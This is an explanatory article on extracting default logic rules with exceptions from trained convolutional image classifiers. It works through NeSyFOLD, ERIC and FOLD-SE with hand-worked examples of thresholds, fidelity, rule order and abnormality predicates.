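# Extracting default rules with exceptions from trained neural networks

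## Default rules, trained classifiers and what extraction means

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into a set of symbolic rules that a person can read. A trained network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, often millions of them, and a reader can't use these in any useful way to explain why the network labelled one photograph "bathroom" and another "bedroom". El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first extraction method to 1988 and selected 89 papers for their review. Research was active through the 1990s, then declined, and has picked up again with the renewed interest in interpretability. Most of the methods they found suit shallow networks, which have few layers.

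People extract rules partly to catch bad reasoning that good test scores hide. Odense's *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks* (2019) retells the case of a machine-learning system that predicted the survival of hospital patients and marked an especially deadly combination of symptoms as safe for discharge. Patients with those symptoms had survived more often in the data because staff had rushed them to emergency care. The system fitted its data well, and people found the error only when they inspected its decisions.

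Rules about the world tend to have exceptions, so a list of exceptionless rules is often either wrong or long. One family of extraction methods therefore produces default rules, which allow exceptions.

### Default rules

A default rule holds unless an exception applies. For example, birds fly unless they are penguins. Classical logic handles such rules badly. "All birds fly" contradicts the fact that penguins do not, while "all birds that are not penguins fly" doesn't let us conclude that a particular bird flies until we have proved that it is not a penguin. People draw the conclusion without that proof. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic*, we hear that Tweety is a bird and infer that Tweety flies, then retract that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin or a kiwi.

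The computer scientist Raymond Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed a formal logic for inferences of this kind. In his notation the bird rule looks like this:

```
bird(X) : M ¬penguin(X)
-----------------------
        flies(X)
```

The prerequisite, before the colon, is that X is a bird. The justification follows the colon. The sign ¬ means "not" and M means "it is consistent to believe that", so the justification requires that nothing known implies that X is a penguin. The conclusion, below the line, is that X flies. A default may have several justifications, one for each known kind of exception. Reiter held that such conclusions are best viewed as beliefs, which later observations may modify or overturn. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because adding a fact can remove a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic.

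The same default has a form that a computer can run directly. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, a system that extracts default rules from image classifiers, write it as a rule of a logic program:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

The head is to the left of `:-` and the body is to the right. The sign means "if", a comma means "and", and the capital X stands for any individual. The prerequisite has become an ordinary condition, and the justification has become a condition with `not` in front of it.

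### Negation as failure, and exceptions to exceptions

That `not` is negation as failure, which is weaker than the "not" of classical logic. `not penguin(X)` counts as true when the program cannot derive `penguin(X)`. Suppose the program contains the facts `bird(tweety)`, `bird(pingu)` and `penguin(pingu)`. It cannot derive `penguin(tweety)`, so it concludes that Tweety flies. It can derive `penguin(pingu)`, so the condition fails for Pingu, and the program has no other way to conclude that Pingu flies. If we added the fact `penguin(tweety)`, the program would no longer conclude that Tweety flies.

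Once there are ostriches and kiwis as well as penguins, the body of the rule grows with every new exception. The remedy is an abnormality predicate, an invented predicate that collects the exceptions to one rule. The idea has a history in the work of John McCarthy, who suggested, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts, that a reasoner should presume the situation to be as free of abnormalities as its knowledge allows. With abnormality predicates, exceptions can also have exceptions of their own. A fanciful program about a penguin with a jetpack shows the pattern:

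```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X)   :- penguin(X), not ab2(X).
ab1(X)   :- ostrich(X).
ab2(X)   :- jetpack(X).
```

Given only that Pingu is a bird and a penguin, the program cannot derive `ab2(pingu)`, so it derives `ab1(pingu)`, which blocks the conclusion that Pingu flies. If `jetpack(pingu)` is added, `ab2(pingu)` holds, `ab1(pingu)` fails, and the program concludes that Pingu flies. The names `ab1` and `ab2` have no meaning beyond the rules that define them, so a reader who wants to know what counts as abnormal has to trace those rules.

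Negation as failure can also make a program ambiguous. The two rules `p :- not q.` and `q :- not p.` have two equally good models, that is, two sets of conclusions that agree with the rules. In one, p holds and q has no support, and in the other, q holds and p has none. The single rule `p :- not p.` has no model. Both problems come from a cycle that passes through `not`. A stratified answer set program has no such cycles. Its predicates can be numbered so that each has a higher number than any predicate that appears under `not` in its rules, and a number at least as high as any that appears there without `not`. In the jetpack program, the facts and `ab2` get 0, `ab1` gets 1 and `flies` gets 2. The computer works upwards from 0, so `ab1` is settled before any rule for `flies` needs it, and exactly one model results. This matters for a classifier because two models could put the same picture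 in two different classes.

### A trained image classifier

The network is usually a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers in which each layer computes its numbers from the output of the layer before. A single unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed function to produce a number called its activation. In the convolutional layers, the units that matter for extraction are filters. A filter scans its input for one kind of pattern and produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values where the pattern occurs. Filters in the early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger things. Padalkar and colleagues build on a 2014 finding that the last-layer filters of networks trained to classify scenes come to detect objects. The final layers use further weights to combine the feature maps of the last convolutional layer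 into one score per class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score. Training adjusts all the weights step by step to reduce the network's error on labelled images.

If each filter counts simply as active or inactive for a given image, a default rule can be about filters as easily as about birds. Padalkar and colleagues give this example:

```
target(X,'2') :- not 3(X), 54(X), not ab1(X).
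```

Image X belongs to class 2 if filter 54 is active and filter 3 is not, unless the exception `ab1` applies. Unlike in the Tweety example, negation as failure leaves no uncertainty here, because the network computes an activation for every filter on every image. A missing fact about filter 3 therefore means that filter 3 was inactive.

### Three ways into the network

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed the classification of extraction methods that later surveys have mostly followed. It has five dimensions: the form of the rules, their quality, the algorithm's computational complexity, its portability from one network to another, and its translucency, meaning how much of the network's interior it uses. Translucency is the dimension that has remained in common use, and it divides methods into pedagogical, decompositional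 and eclectic.

A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and uses only its outputs. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, grows a decision tree in this way. It uses the network to label both the training examples and new examples that it generates, so that it has enough data to choose splits in the lower branches, where ordinary tree learners have only a few examples. It always expands the node with the most potential to increase the tree's agreement with the network, scored as the share of examples that reach the node times the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. The black box does not have to be a neural network, and Craven and Shavlik point out that the procedure could also extract trees from a nearest-neighbour classifier.

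Decompositional methods find rules for each hidden and output unit separately, then chain them into rules from inputs to outputs. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gives the Subset algorithm as a representative example. Such a method searches for sets of inputs that suffice to activate a unit whatever the other inputs do. Take an invented unit with three yes-or-no inputs a, b and c, weights 4, 3 and −2, and a threshold of 3.5. Inputs a and b together suffice, since the sum is 5 even with c on. So does a without c, since the sum is at least 4. In all other cases the unit is inactive. Written as a default rule, the unit is active if a is on, unless c is on, but b is an exception to that exception. Both exceptions follow from the weights and threshold.

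The method relies on every hidden unit behaving like a switch, which real units do only roughly, and the number of subsets it has to search grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Craven and Shavlik add that algorithms of this type typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand.

Eclectic methods use knowledge of the network's architecture or weights to assist a symbolic learner, a program that induces rules from labelled examples. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) quotes this definition from Andrews and colleagues. Zhou's example is DEDEC, which ranks the input attributes by their bearing on the network's outputs. The boundaries between classes are unclear, however. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) appears to count DEDEC among the black-box methods. Padalkar and colleagues call NeSyFOLD decompositional, but it derives its rules by running a symbolic learner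 over filter activations, which seems to fit the eclectic definition at least as well. It is more important to know which numbers from the network a method uses than which class it is put in.

### Accuracy, fidelity and size

Two questions about a rule set have numerical answers that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the rules classify correctly. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the original network give the same class. In Zhou's notation, where x is an input from the test set, h(x) its correct class, f_N(x) the network's output and f_R(x) the output of the rules:

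```
accuracy = 1 − Prob{ f_R(x) ≠ h(x) }
fidelity = 1 − Prob{ f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x) }
```

Craven and Shavlik's results show that an extracted tree's accuracy can differ from its fidelity, the share of cases on which it agrees with the network. On a heart-disease data set, the network was right on 84.5% of cases and the tree that TREPAN extracted from it on 81.8%, with a fidelity of 94.1%. A standard tree learner trained on the data alone reached 71.0%. On a data set of DNA sequences, the extracted tree was right on 87.6% of cases but agreed with the network on only 85.7%.

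Size needs measuring too, because high fidelity alone is easy to achieve. Odense argues that in most cases some symbolic system can represent a network to any desired degree of accuracy, but that such a system may be no more interpretable than the network. It is an open question for each network whether a rule set can be both small and close to the network, and he thinks that often none can. Rule-set size here means the total number of conditions in the bodies of all the rules, so the jetpack program above has size 6. Padalkar and colleagues justify this measure with human evaluations in which people found rule sets harder to interpret as they grew. Size is still only a proxy for interpretability, since six conditions on well-named objects are easier to follow than six on numbered filters.

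### What the rules are for

When a network misclassifies a picture, the extracted rules can either copy the mistake and lose accuracy or classify the picture correctly and lose fidelity to the network. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and argues that researchers had confused two goals. If the goal is to understand the network, the rules need fidelity and their accuracy doesn't matter. Rules that are more accurate than the network are even undesirable, because they cannot describe how it works. If the goal is a readable and accurate classifier, and the network is only a tool for building it, the rules don't need fidelity.

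For rules built on a network's internal activations it helps to split this further, because an extracted rule set can play three roles.

The extracted rules can serve as an explanation of the original network. The network still makes the decisions, and the rules are a description of it that may be right or wrong.

The extracted rules can replace the network's final layers. The early layers still turn the image into activations, but the rules choose the class. NeSyFOLD builds hybrid models of this kind. There is some reason to replace only the final layers. Odense extracted rules from every layer of a range of deep networks and found that generally only the last layer yielded rules that were both simple and accurate. Rules for a whole deep network also have to feed into one another, so errors in the lower layers compound.

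It can also be a new classifier that uses the network only as a source of features. The symbolic learner gets the activations together with the correct labels, so what the network's final layers did with those activations does not affect what it learns. The same is true of linear probes, the simple classifiers that interpretability researchers train on a network's internal activations to find out what information is present there. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that detecting information in a layer does not explain how the network uses it to produce an output.

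The same rules could serve in all three roles, so a reader cannot tell from the rules alone which claim their publisher is entitled to make.

### Faithful and plausible

A rule set is faithful if it describes how the network reaches its outputs. It is plausible if it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. A rule set with high fidelity can still be unfaithful, since two procedures can reach the same answers in different ways.

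An invented case makes the gap concrete. A network sorts photographs into bathrooms and bedrooms. Three of its filters matter to the story: one is active when there is a bathtub in the picture, one when there are white tiles, and one when there is a bed. The final layer computes

```
score = 5·tiles + 0·bathtub − 4·bed − 2
```

with 1 for an active filter and 0 for an inactive one, and the output is "bathroom" when the score is above zero. The bathtub filter has a weight of zero, so it has no influence at all. But in the photographs at hand every room with a tub has tiles and every room with tiles has a tub, so the two filters have identical records. A symbolic learner that needs one of them has no reason to prefer either, and happens to pick the bathtub:

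```
bathroom(X) :- bathtub(X), not bed(X).
```

The rule agrees with the network on all of these photographs, so its fidelity is 100%. The rule-set size is 2 and the rule looks plausible, but it misdescribes how the network classifies them. Switching the bathtub filter off by hand leaves the score for an ordinary bathroom at 3, so the network still outputs "bathroom" but the rule no longer does. Switching off the tile filter instead lowers the score to −2, so the network outputs "bedroom" while the rule still outputs "bathroom". A photograph of a tiled shower room with no tub would have exposed the difference, but the test set did not contain one. Most readers would probably find the faithful rule, "bathroom if tiles, unless bed", a worse explanation.

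If an engineer replaces the final layer with the bathtub rule, the rule decides the class and faithfully describes how the hybrid model gets from filters to classes. It is still just as wrong a description of the original network.

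## Turning a network's activations into true-or-false predicates

The bathtub rule treats a filter as either active or inactive. In a real network, a filter produces a grid of numbers for each image, but a symbolic learner needs a single true-or-false value. NeSyFOLD converts the grid into that value in its first stage, which runs after training and doesn't change the network's weights.

Padalkar and colleagues took VGG16, a standard network with 13 convolutional layers, already trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and trained it further on scenes or traffic signs. Its last convolutional layer has 512 filters, and each produces a 14 by 14 feature map of activations for a 224 by 224 pixel image. Sawant and Krejčí think convolutional networks suit rule extraction better than transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because single filters tend to detect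 local visual concepts.

### From a feature map to a 0 or a 1

Every training image passes through the trained network once, and filter k produces a feature map A(i,k) for image i. NeSyFOLD reduces each map to its L2 norm, a(i,k), which is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. For example, a 2×2 map with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) has the norm √(9 + 16) = 5.

Each filter then gets its own threshold θ(k), and b(i,k) is the resulting 0 or 1:

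```
θ(k)   = 0.6 · mean(k) + 0.7 · sd(k)
b(i,k) = 1 if a(i,k) > θ(k), otherwise 0
```

Here mean(k) and sd(k) are the mean and standard deviation of filter k's norms over all the training images. The experimenter chooses the weights 0.6 and 0.7, and Padalkar and colleagues used the same pair for every task.

Suppose there are only five training images, and filter 54 has these norms:

| Training image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
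|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Entry for filter 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mean is 5. The squared differences are 9, 1, 1, 1 and 16, which average 5.6, so the standard deviation is about 2.37. The threshold is 3 + 1.66, or about 4.66, and only images 4 and 5 exceed it. The five entries form filter 54's column in the activation table, where each image has a row. The other 511 filters have their own columns, and the last column holds the class. The predicate `54(X)` is true of an image if its row has a 1 in column 54.

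NeSyFOLD keeps these thresholds when it classifies new images, so whether a filter counts as active depends partly on the mix of training images. For example, a filter might have norm 10 on every bedroom and 0 on everything else. If half the training images are bedrooms, the mean and the standard deviation are both 5 and the threshold is 6.5. If one in ten is a bedroom, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 3 and the threshold is 2.7. If the filter has norm 5 on a new photograph showing the corner of a bed, the predicate is false in the first case and true in the second.

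### What the conversion discards

The norm discards position. Swapping the two rows of the tiny map above leaves its norm at 5. A map with 2.5 in all four cells also has norm 5, so a strong response in a few places can have the same norm as a weak response everywhere. The extracted rules cannot use such differences, although VGG16's final layers can, because they have a separate weight for each position in each map.

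The threshold then discards how strongly the filter responded. Images 4 and 5 both get a 1, although their norms are 6 and 9. Suppose, to simplify, that the final layers computed a "bathroom" score as 2·norm − 14. Image 4 would score −2 and image 5 would score 4, so the network would put them in different classes, but a rule that used only this filter's 0 or 1 could not separate them. Taking norms and applying thresholds turns the 100,352 activations (14 × 14 × 512) for one image into 512 zeros and ones.

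In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that binarizing activations is the root cause of the accuracy that hybrid models lose. Training shapes the filters to supply continuous values to the final layers, but extraction then reduces those values to true or false. The paper adds a training loss that pushes activations towards 0 or 1 before extraction. The diagnosis is plausible, but hybrid models also lose accuracy when the rule learner misses patterns in the table of binarized activations.

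Activations can also be used without first converting them to true-or-false predicates. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, replace the final layers with a tree in which each split compares a weighted sum of a few features with a threshold. Such a tree can distinguish a 6 from a 9, but a reader has to interpret the weighted sums, whereas a default rule contains only conditions that hold or fail.

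The threshold also affects faithfulness. The original network has no threshold at 4.66. The extraction introduced it, so a rule that begins "if filter 54 is active" is at best an approximate description of that network. In a hybrid model, the thresholds are part of the computation that picks the class.

### What the threshold does not take into account

The formula computes the threshold from the norms alone, ignoring the class labels. Suppose images 1 to 4 are bedrooms and image 5 is a bathroom. A threshold of 7 would separate the classes, but the formula gives 4.66, which puts one bedroom on the same side as the bathroom. The symbolic learner can't correct this because it doesn't receive the norms. A decision-tree learner working on the raw norms would choose its own thresholds, but it might split the same filter in several places and produce conditions that are harder to read.

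*WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026) provides some evidence of how much the placement of thresholds matters. It concerns networks built from logic gates, which also need binary inputs. On JSC, a particle physics classification task, thresholds fixed in advance from the data distribution needed about 20 bits per input feature to reach their best accuracy, while thresholds adjusted during training reached a comparable accuracy, roughly 70%, with only 5 bits. This result is only suggestive for NeSyFOLD, which uses one bit per filter and a threshold fixed by formula, because filters in a trained network are not raw inputs.

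The formula also does not use the final layers that the rules will replace. A filter still gets a column even if those layers give it no weight, which is how the bathtub filter in the earlier example could end up in a rule.

### ERIC's thresholds, and rules for several layers

NeSyFOLD's first stage closely follows *ERIC*, an older system that Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) built at Fujitsu's European laboratory to approximate a convolutional network with a logic program. ERIC uses the L1 norm, the sum of the activations' absolute values. The tiny map with 3 and 4 in it has an L1 norm of 7, and the map with 2.5 in every cell has an L1 norm of 10, so ERIC's norm is higher for the response spread over the whole image, while NeSyFOLD's is the same for both. Townsend and colleagues report in a footnote, without figures, that L1 gave higher fidelity than L2 in preliminary experiments.

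ERIC's threshold is the filter's mean norm over the training images. NeSyFOLD's threshold is above the mean when the standard deviation is more than four-sevenths of the mean, and below it otherwise. For filter 54, it is slightly below the mean. A more selective filter, with norms 0, 0, 0, 3 and 7, has mean 2 and standard deviation 2.76, so NeSyFOLD's threshold is about 3.13. A norm of 3 would therefore count as active under ERIC's formula but not under NeSyFOLD's. In general, NeSyFOLD's threshold is higher than ERIC's for filters that respond strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest.

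ERIC writes inactive as −1 instead of 0, which doesn't affect the logic. A more important difference is that ERIC learns its rules for the last step from the network's own outputs, so the rules are meant to imitate the network even where it is wrong. ERIC also takes the activations after pooling, which shrinks each map, usually by keeping the largest value in every small patch. Townsend and colleagues suspect that this helps, because accuracy jumped when they extracted rules from layer 10, which, like layer 13, feeds into a pooling step.

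It is hard to say which way of binarizing is better, because ERIC and NeSyFOLD also use different rule learners. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues compared NeSyFOLD with the figures in the ERIC papers. The networks also differed on the road scenes, since Townsend and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

ERIC can also extract rules from several layers at once. To build a program that starts at layer 12, for example, ERIC binarizes the filters of layers 12 and 13 on the training images. It then learns one set of rules that predicts the state of each layer-13 filter from the layer-12 filters, and another that predicts the class from layer 13. When the program classifies a new image, it measures only the layer-12 filters. It derives the layer-13 states and the class by rule, and treats a layer-13 filter as inactive if no rule for it fires.

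Such a program describes more of the network because it also has rules for how the later filters become active, but it is larger and less accurate. Even with rules from the last convolutional layer alone, average accuracy on the validation images was about ten percentage points below the network's. As Townsend and colleagues added layers, going back from 13 to 8, accuracy fell further and the program grew exponentially, even though they had tightened the condition that stops a tree from branching. They presume that accuracy falls because binarizing more filters loses more information.

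A deeper obstacle may be the hard limits that *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) reports on describing hidden units with M-of-N rules, which are true when at least M of N listed conditions are true. More complex rules did not remove these limits, and the paper leaves open whether a better extraction method could. It found the final layer, roughly where NeSyFOLD works, to be a promising target.

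### Grouping similar filters

Using one predicate per filter is questionable because several filters in the last layer may together represent a single concept. In *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Padalkar and Gupta (2023) therefore use one predicate for each group of filters. For each filter, they find the ten images on which its feature map has the highest norm. On each of these images, they compare that map with every other filter's map by cosine similarity. This multiplies the two maps cell by cell, sums the products and divides by the product of the two norms. The result is 1 for maps with the same pattern, whatever their strength, and 0 for maps that never respond in the same place.

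For example, a map with 3 in the top left and 4 in the bottom right has similarity 24/25 = 0.96 with a map that has 4 and 3 in those places, and similarity 0 with a map that responds only in the other two corners. A filter's group contains every filter whose average similarity to it over the ten images exceeds a chosen cut-off, which was 0.8 for the rule sets that Padalkar and Gupta print. Each filter has its own group, and groups can overlap.

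For each image, the group's norm is the mean of its members' norms, and the same threshold formula used for single filters then applies to the group. The positions of activations help determine which filters are grouped, but the group's norm discards this information. The similarity between filters is calculated from ten images, all chosen because one filter responds strongly to them, so two filters in a group may behave quite differently on other images.

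Padalkar and Gupta averaged their results over five runs:

| Task | Rule-set size, single filters | Rule-set size, groups | Fidelity, single filters | Fidelity, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 28 | 11 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 49 | 31 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 60 | 53 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Five indoor scenes | 131 | 83 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
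| Ten indoor scenes | 78 | 184 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Ten handwritten digits | 271 | 216 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 43 traffic signs | 418 | 320 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Except on the ten scenes, grouping makes the rule set smaller and easier to read but hardly changes its fidelity to the network.

### The ten-scene task

On the ten scenes, the rule learner found no rules in two of the five runs with single filters and in one of the five with groups. The spread that Padalkar and Gupta report is consistent with counting each failed run as zero. If they did, fidelity in the successful runs averaged about 0.38 with single filters and 0.41 with groups, so most of the apparent gain comes from having one fewer failed run.

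They blame binarization. More classes need more filters, so binarizing them loses more information, and the loss grows quickly with 40,000 training images. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the digits also have ten classes and an even larger training set, yet fidelity there was 0.91. In the later NeSyFOLD paper, Padalkar and colleagues point to the images. The indoor scenes have fewer distinct edges, and the network classified only 70% of them correctly, which they take as a sign that its filters had learned poor representations.

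In that paper, they responded by learning the rules for the ten scenes from only the 10% of images in each class with the highest softmax scores (numbers between 0 and 1 that express a network's confidence in a class). This left about 400 of the 4,000 images per class. Fidelity rose to 0.46. Their results for the other scene tasks and the traffic signs are the same in both papers, so the selection probably caused the increase.

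The learner was trained on the network's easiest cases and none of the doubtful ones, where a small difference in activation decides between two classes. Its rules therefore describe at most what the network does with clear examples. Fidelity was measured on the full test set, where the rules and the network disagree on more than half of the images. Choosing clean training examples is legitimate when building a hybrid model, but this one classified only 42% of images correctly, against the network's 70%.

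## Learning rules and exceptions from the activation table

NeSyFOLD passes the activation table to FOLD-SE-M, a symbolic learner built for tabular data such as census records. *FOLD-SE* (Wang and Gupta, 2022) describes the two-class algorithm and its multi-class extension, FOLD-SE-M. The learner has access only to the table, not to the network.

Every filter column holds zeros and ones, so a condition in a rule can only be `54(X)` or `not 54(X)`, where 54 stands for any filter number. FOLD-SE doesn't require this binarization, because it also accepts columns of real numbers and sets its own cut-offs for them.

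### Growing a default and then its exceptions

A rule covers an image if all its conditions hold for that image. To learn rules for bedrooms, the learner treats the bedrooms as positives and all other images as negatives. It starts with an empty body, which covers everything, and proceeds as follows:

1. Add the condition that best separates positives from negatives, and set aside the images that fail it.
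2. Divide the number of negatives that the rule still covers (false positives) by the number of positives that it covers (true positives). If the result is above a limit called `ratio`, go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise stop growing the default. Swap the labels, so that the false positives become the positives, and run the whole procedure on the covered images. The rules that come out define an abnormality predicate. They may need exceptions too, which the learner finds by swapping again.
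4. Discard the rule if it covers fewer positives than a minimum called `tail`.

The learner then removes the positives that the finished rule covers and looks for another rule to cover the rest. It stops when no positives remain or when it can't find a valid rule.

In step 1 it gives each candidate condition a score. Write tp and fp for the true and false positives, tn for the negatives that the condition correctly excludes, fn for the positives that it wrongly excludes, and n for the total:

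```
score = −( √(tp·fp) + √(tn·fn) ) / n
```

A condition that makes no mistakes gets the best possible score, 0. The learner rejects any condition that is wrong on more images than it is right on. The formula Wang and Gupta print has no square roots and doesn't reproduce the scores in their worked example, but the version above reproduces all of them.

A new condition replaces the best one so far only if its score is strictly higher, so ties go to the column that comes first. In the earlier bathroom example, the bathtub and tile filters had identical records, so the learner would use whichever of the two came first, regardless of the network's weights.

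### An exception worked out by hand

Suppose the table has ten images and two filters:

| Images | Filter 54 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bedrooms | 1 | 0 |
| 2 bathrooms | 1 | 1 |
| 3 bathrooms | 0 | 0 |

The learner is building a rule for bedrooms. `54(X)` covers all five bedrooms but also two bathrooms, so it scores −√(5·2)/10 ≈ −0.32. `not 3(X)` covers the five bedrooms and three bathrooms, so it scores −√(5·3)/10 ≈ −0.39. The other two candidates, `3(X)` and `not 54(X)`, are wrong more often than right. The learner therefore starts the default with `54(X)`, which has the higher score.

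The false-to-true positive ratio is 2/5 = 0.4. With `ratio` set to 0.8, that is low enough, so the learner keeps `54(X)` as the whole default and swaps the labels. Now the two bathrooms are the positives and the five bedrooms the negatives. `3(X)` separates them perfectly, and no further exception is necessary:

```
target(X,'bedroom') :- 54(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- 3(X).
```

With `ratio` set to 0.3, the same table gives a different program. Now 0.4 is too high, so the learner returns to step 1 and adds a second condition to the default:

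```
target(X,'bedroom') :- 54(X), not 3(X).
```

Both programs classify every possible image the same way, but only the first has an abnormality predicate, so the presence of `ab1` is not evidence that the network treats filter 3 as an exception. For the real bathroom and bedroom task, the NeSyFOLD preprint by Padalkar and colleagues gives `ratio` as 0.8 in its table of settings and as 0.3 beside the printed rules.

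### What a larger tail removes

The exception above covers two images. With `tail` at 2 or less it survives. With `tail` at 3, the learner discards it, because the minimum applies to exception rules as well as to defaults, and only this remains:

```
target(X,'bedroom') :- 54(X).
```

The two bathrooms with filter 54 active now count as bedrooms. At 6 the default would go too, since it covers only five bedrooms.

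`tail` is set as a fraction of the training set, and Padalkar and colleagues used 0.005 for most tasks. The bathroom and bedroom task has 8,000 training images, so an exception rule must account for at least 40 of them. Even if the network consistently treats 39 unusual bathrooms differently from the rest, the rules cannot include an exception for them alone. This matters if the rules are meant to catch rare errors like the one the hospital system made with its deadly combination of symptoms.

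Using `tail` keeps the rules short. Wang and Gupta give the example of predicting from census records whether a person earns at most $50,000 a year. An older version of the learner, which has no `tail`, produced nine rules, six of them for exceptions. Two of the nine covered 5,427 test records between them, and the other seven covered three. FOLD-SE produced two rules with no exceptions and the same accuracy, 85%. It also uses a different score from the older version, so the improvement can't be attributed to `tail` alone.

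Over eight data sets with several classes, FOLD-SE-M averaged 11 rules, compared with 56 for its predecessor, and average accuracy fell from 95% to 94%. The drop was larger on one of the eight, a set of nursery-school applications, where accuracy fell from 96% to 92%.

### Rule order as a hidden exception

A stratified program has exactly one model, but that model can put an image in two classes at once if rules for both classes apply. NeSyFOLD avoids this by treating its rules as a decision list. The interpreter checks the rules from the top and assigns the class given by the first one that applies. The rules are ordered by how many training images they cover.

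A reader who takes the rules one at a time will therefore misread them. Take this list:

```
target(X,'bedroom')  :- bed(X).
target(X,'bathroom') :- not kitchen_items(X).
target(X,'kitchen')  :- refrigerator(X).
```

On its own, the second rule would make every bedroom without kitchen items a bathroom. It works only because the first rule has already dealt with the bedrooms. To remove the dependence on order, each rule needs the failure of the earlier rules among its conditions:

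```
target(X,'bedroom')  :- bed(X).
target(X,'bathroom') :- not bed(X), not kitchen_items(X).
target(X,'kitchen')  :- not bed(X), kitchen_items(X), refrigerator(X).
```

The rule-set size has doubled from 3 to 6. The new form also shows that no rule applies when kitchen items are present but there is no bed and no refrigerator. For example, a photograph of a stove and a row of cabinets, with the refrigerator out of frame, gets no class. *FOLD-RM* (Wang, Shakerin and Gupta, 2022), which introduced the multi-class procedure, counts an image that no rule covers as one the model fails to classify.

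The same thing happens in published lists. Padalkar and colleagues print a list of six rules for a network that had extra training to make its filters more selective. From the top, the rules are:

| Position | Class | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | street | `building1` active |
| 2 | forest road | `trees1` active |
| 3 | desert road | `sky2` active |
| 4 | forest road | `tree1` active |
| 5 | desert road | `sky1` active, `building2` inactive |
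| 6 | street | `building2` active |

The names are labels that a later step attaches to the filters, and the digits tell apart filters with the same label. The size is 7 and there is no abnormality predicate, so the list looks like six simple facts about roads. Without the order, it becomes:

```
target(X,'street')      :- building1(X).
target(X,'forest_road') :- trees1(X), not building1(X).
target(X,'desert_road') :- sky2(X), not building1(X),
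                           not trees1(X).
target(X,'forest_road') :- tree1(X), not building1(X),
                           not sky2(X).
target(X,'desert_road') :- sky1(X), not building2(X),
                           not building1(X), not trees1(X),
                           not tree1(X).
target(X,'street')      :- building2(X), not trees1(X),
                           not sky2(X), not tree1(X).
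```

This version has 18 conditions, even after removing those that don't affect the class. Eleven of them are exceptions that were only implied by the order of the rules in the printed list. The standard measure of size doesn't count such exceptions, so it makes any decision list look smaller than it is. The rules cover every image except those on which all six filters are inactive.

Order can even make a rule useless. The printed list for bathrooms and bedrooms, from a network without the extra training, contains these two rules in succession:

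```
target(X,'bathroom') :- not bed3(X).
target(X,'bedroom')  :- not bed3(X).
```

The second rule never applies, because the first already covers every image with that filter inactive. The learner probably added the second for bedrooms that the first had wrongly covered. Someone checking the list for odd reasoning might spend time on it, although it has no effect on the hybrid model.

### How often exceptions appear

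The preprint prints ten rule sets, two for each of five tasks. One of each pair comes from a network with ordinary training and the other from a network retrained with Elite BackProp, a method that concentrates each class on a few filters. Counting the rules that define a class and the rules that define an abnormality predicate gives this:

| Task | Ordinary: class rules | Ordinary: exception rules | Sparse: class rules | Sparse: exception rules |
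|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 12 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 10 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 8 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Five indoor scenes | 9 | 50 | 7 | 11 |

Nine of the ten rule sets contain abnormality predicates. Each printed set comes from a single run, so another run could have given different counts. Wang and Gupta print four rule sets that FOLD-SE learned from ordinary tables with `ratio` at 0.5, and only one has exceptions.

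The rule set for the five indoor scenes has 50 exception rules, largely because Padalkar and colleagues set `ratio` to 5 for this task. Training images outside a class outnumber those inside it by four to one, so the limit of 5 is met before the learner adds any condition, and almost any sensible first condition will satisfy it. Seven of the nine class rules have a default with just one condition. The first default for a kitchen uses a filter labelled "chair", and the first for a dining room uses one labelled "cabinet". Most of what distinguishes the classes is in the exceptions, so a reader who skims only the defaults will learn little.

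Exceptions can also nest. The deepest chain is in the sparse network's rules for the same five scenes (`sink1` is short for the label `sink1_wall1_toilet1`):

```
target(X,'dining_room') :- cabinet1(X), not ab8(X).
ab8(X) :- not wall3_cabinet4(X), not ab7(X).
ab7(X) :- not sink1(X), not bed2(X),
          not chair3(X), not ab6(X).
ab6(X) :- not cabinet3(X), not ab5(X).
ab5(X) :- not chair3(X), not ab4(X).
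ab4(X) :- not wall2(X), not cabinet2(X).
```

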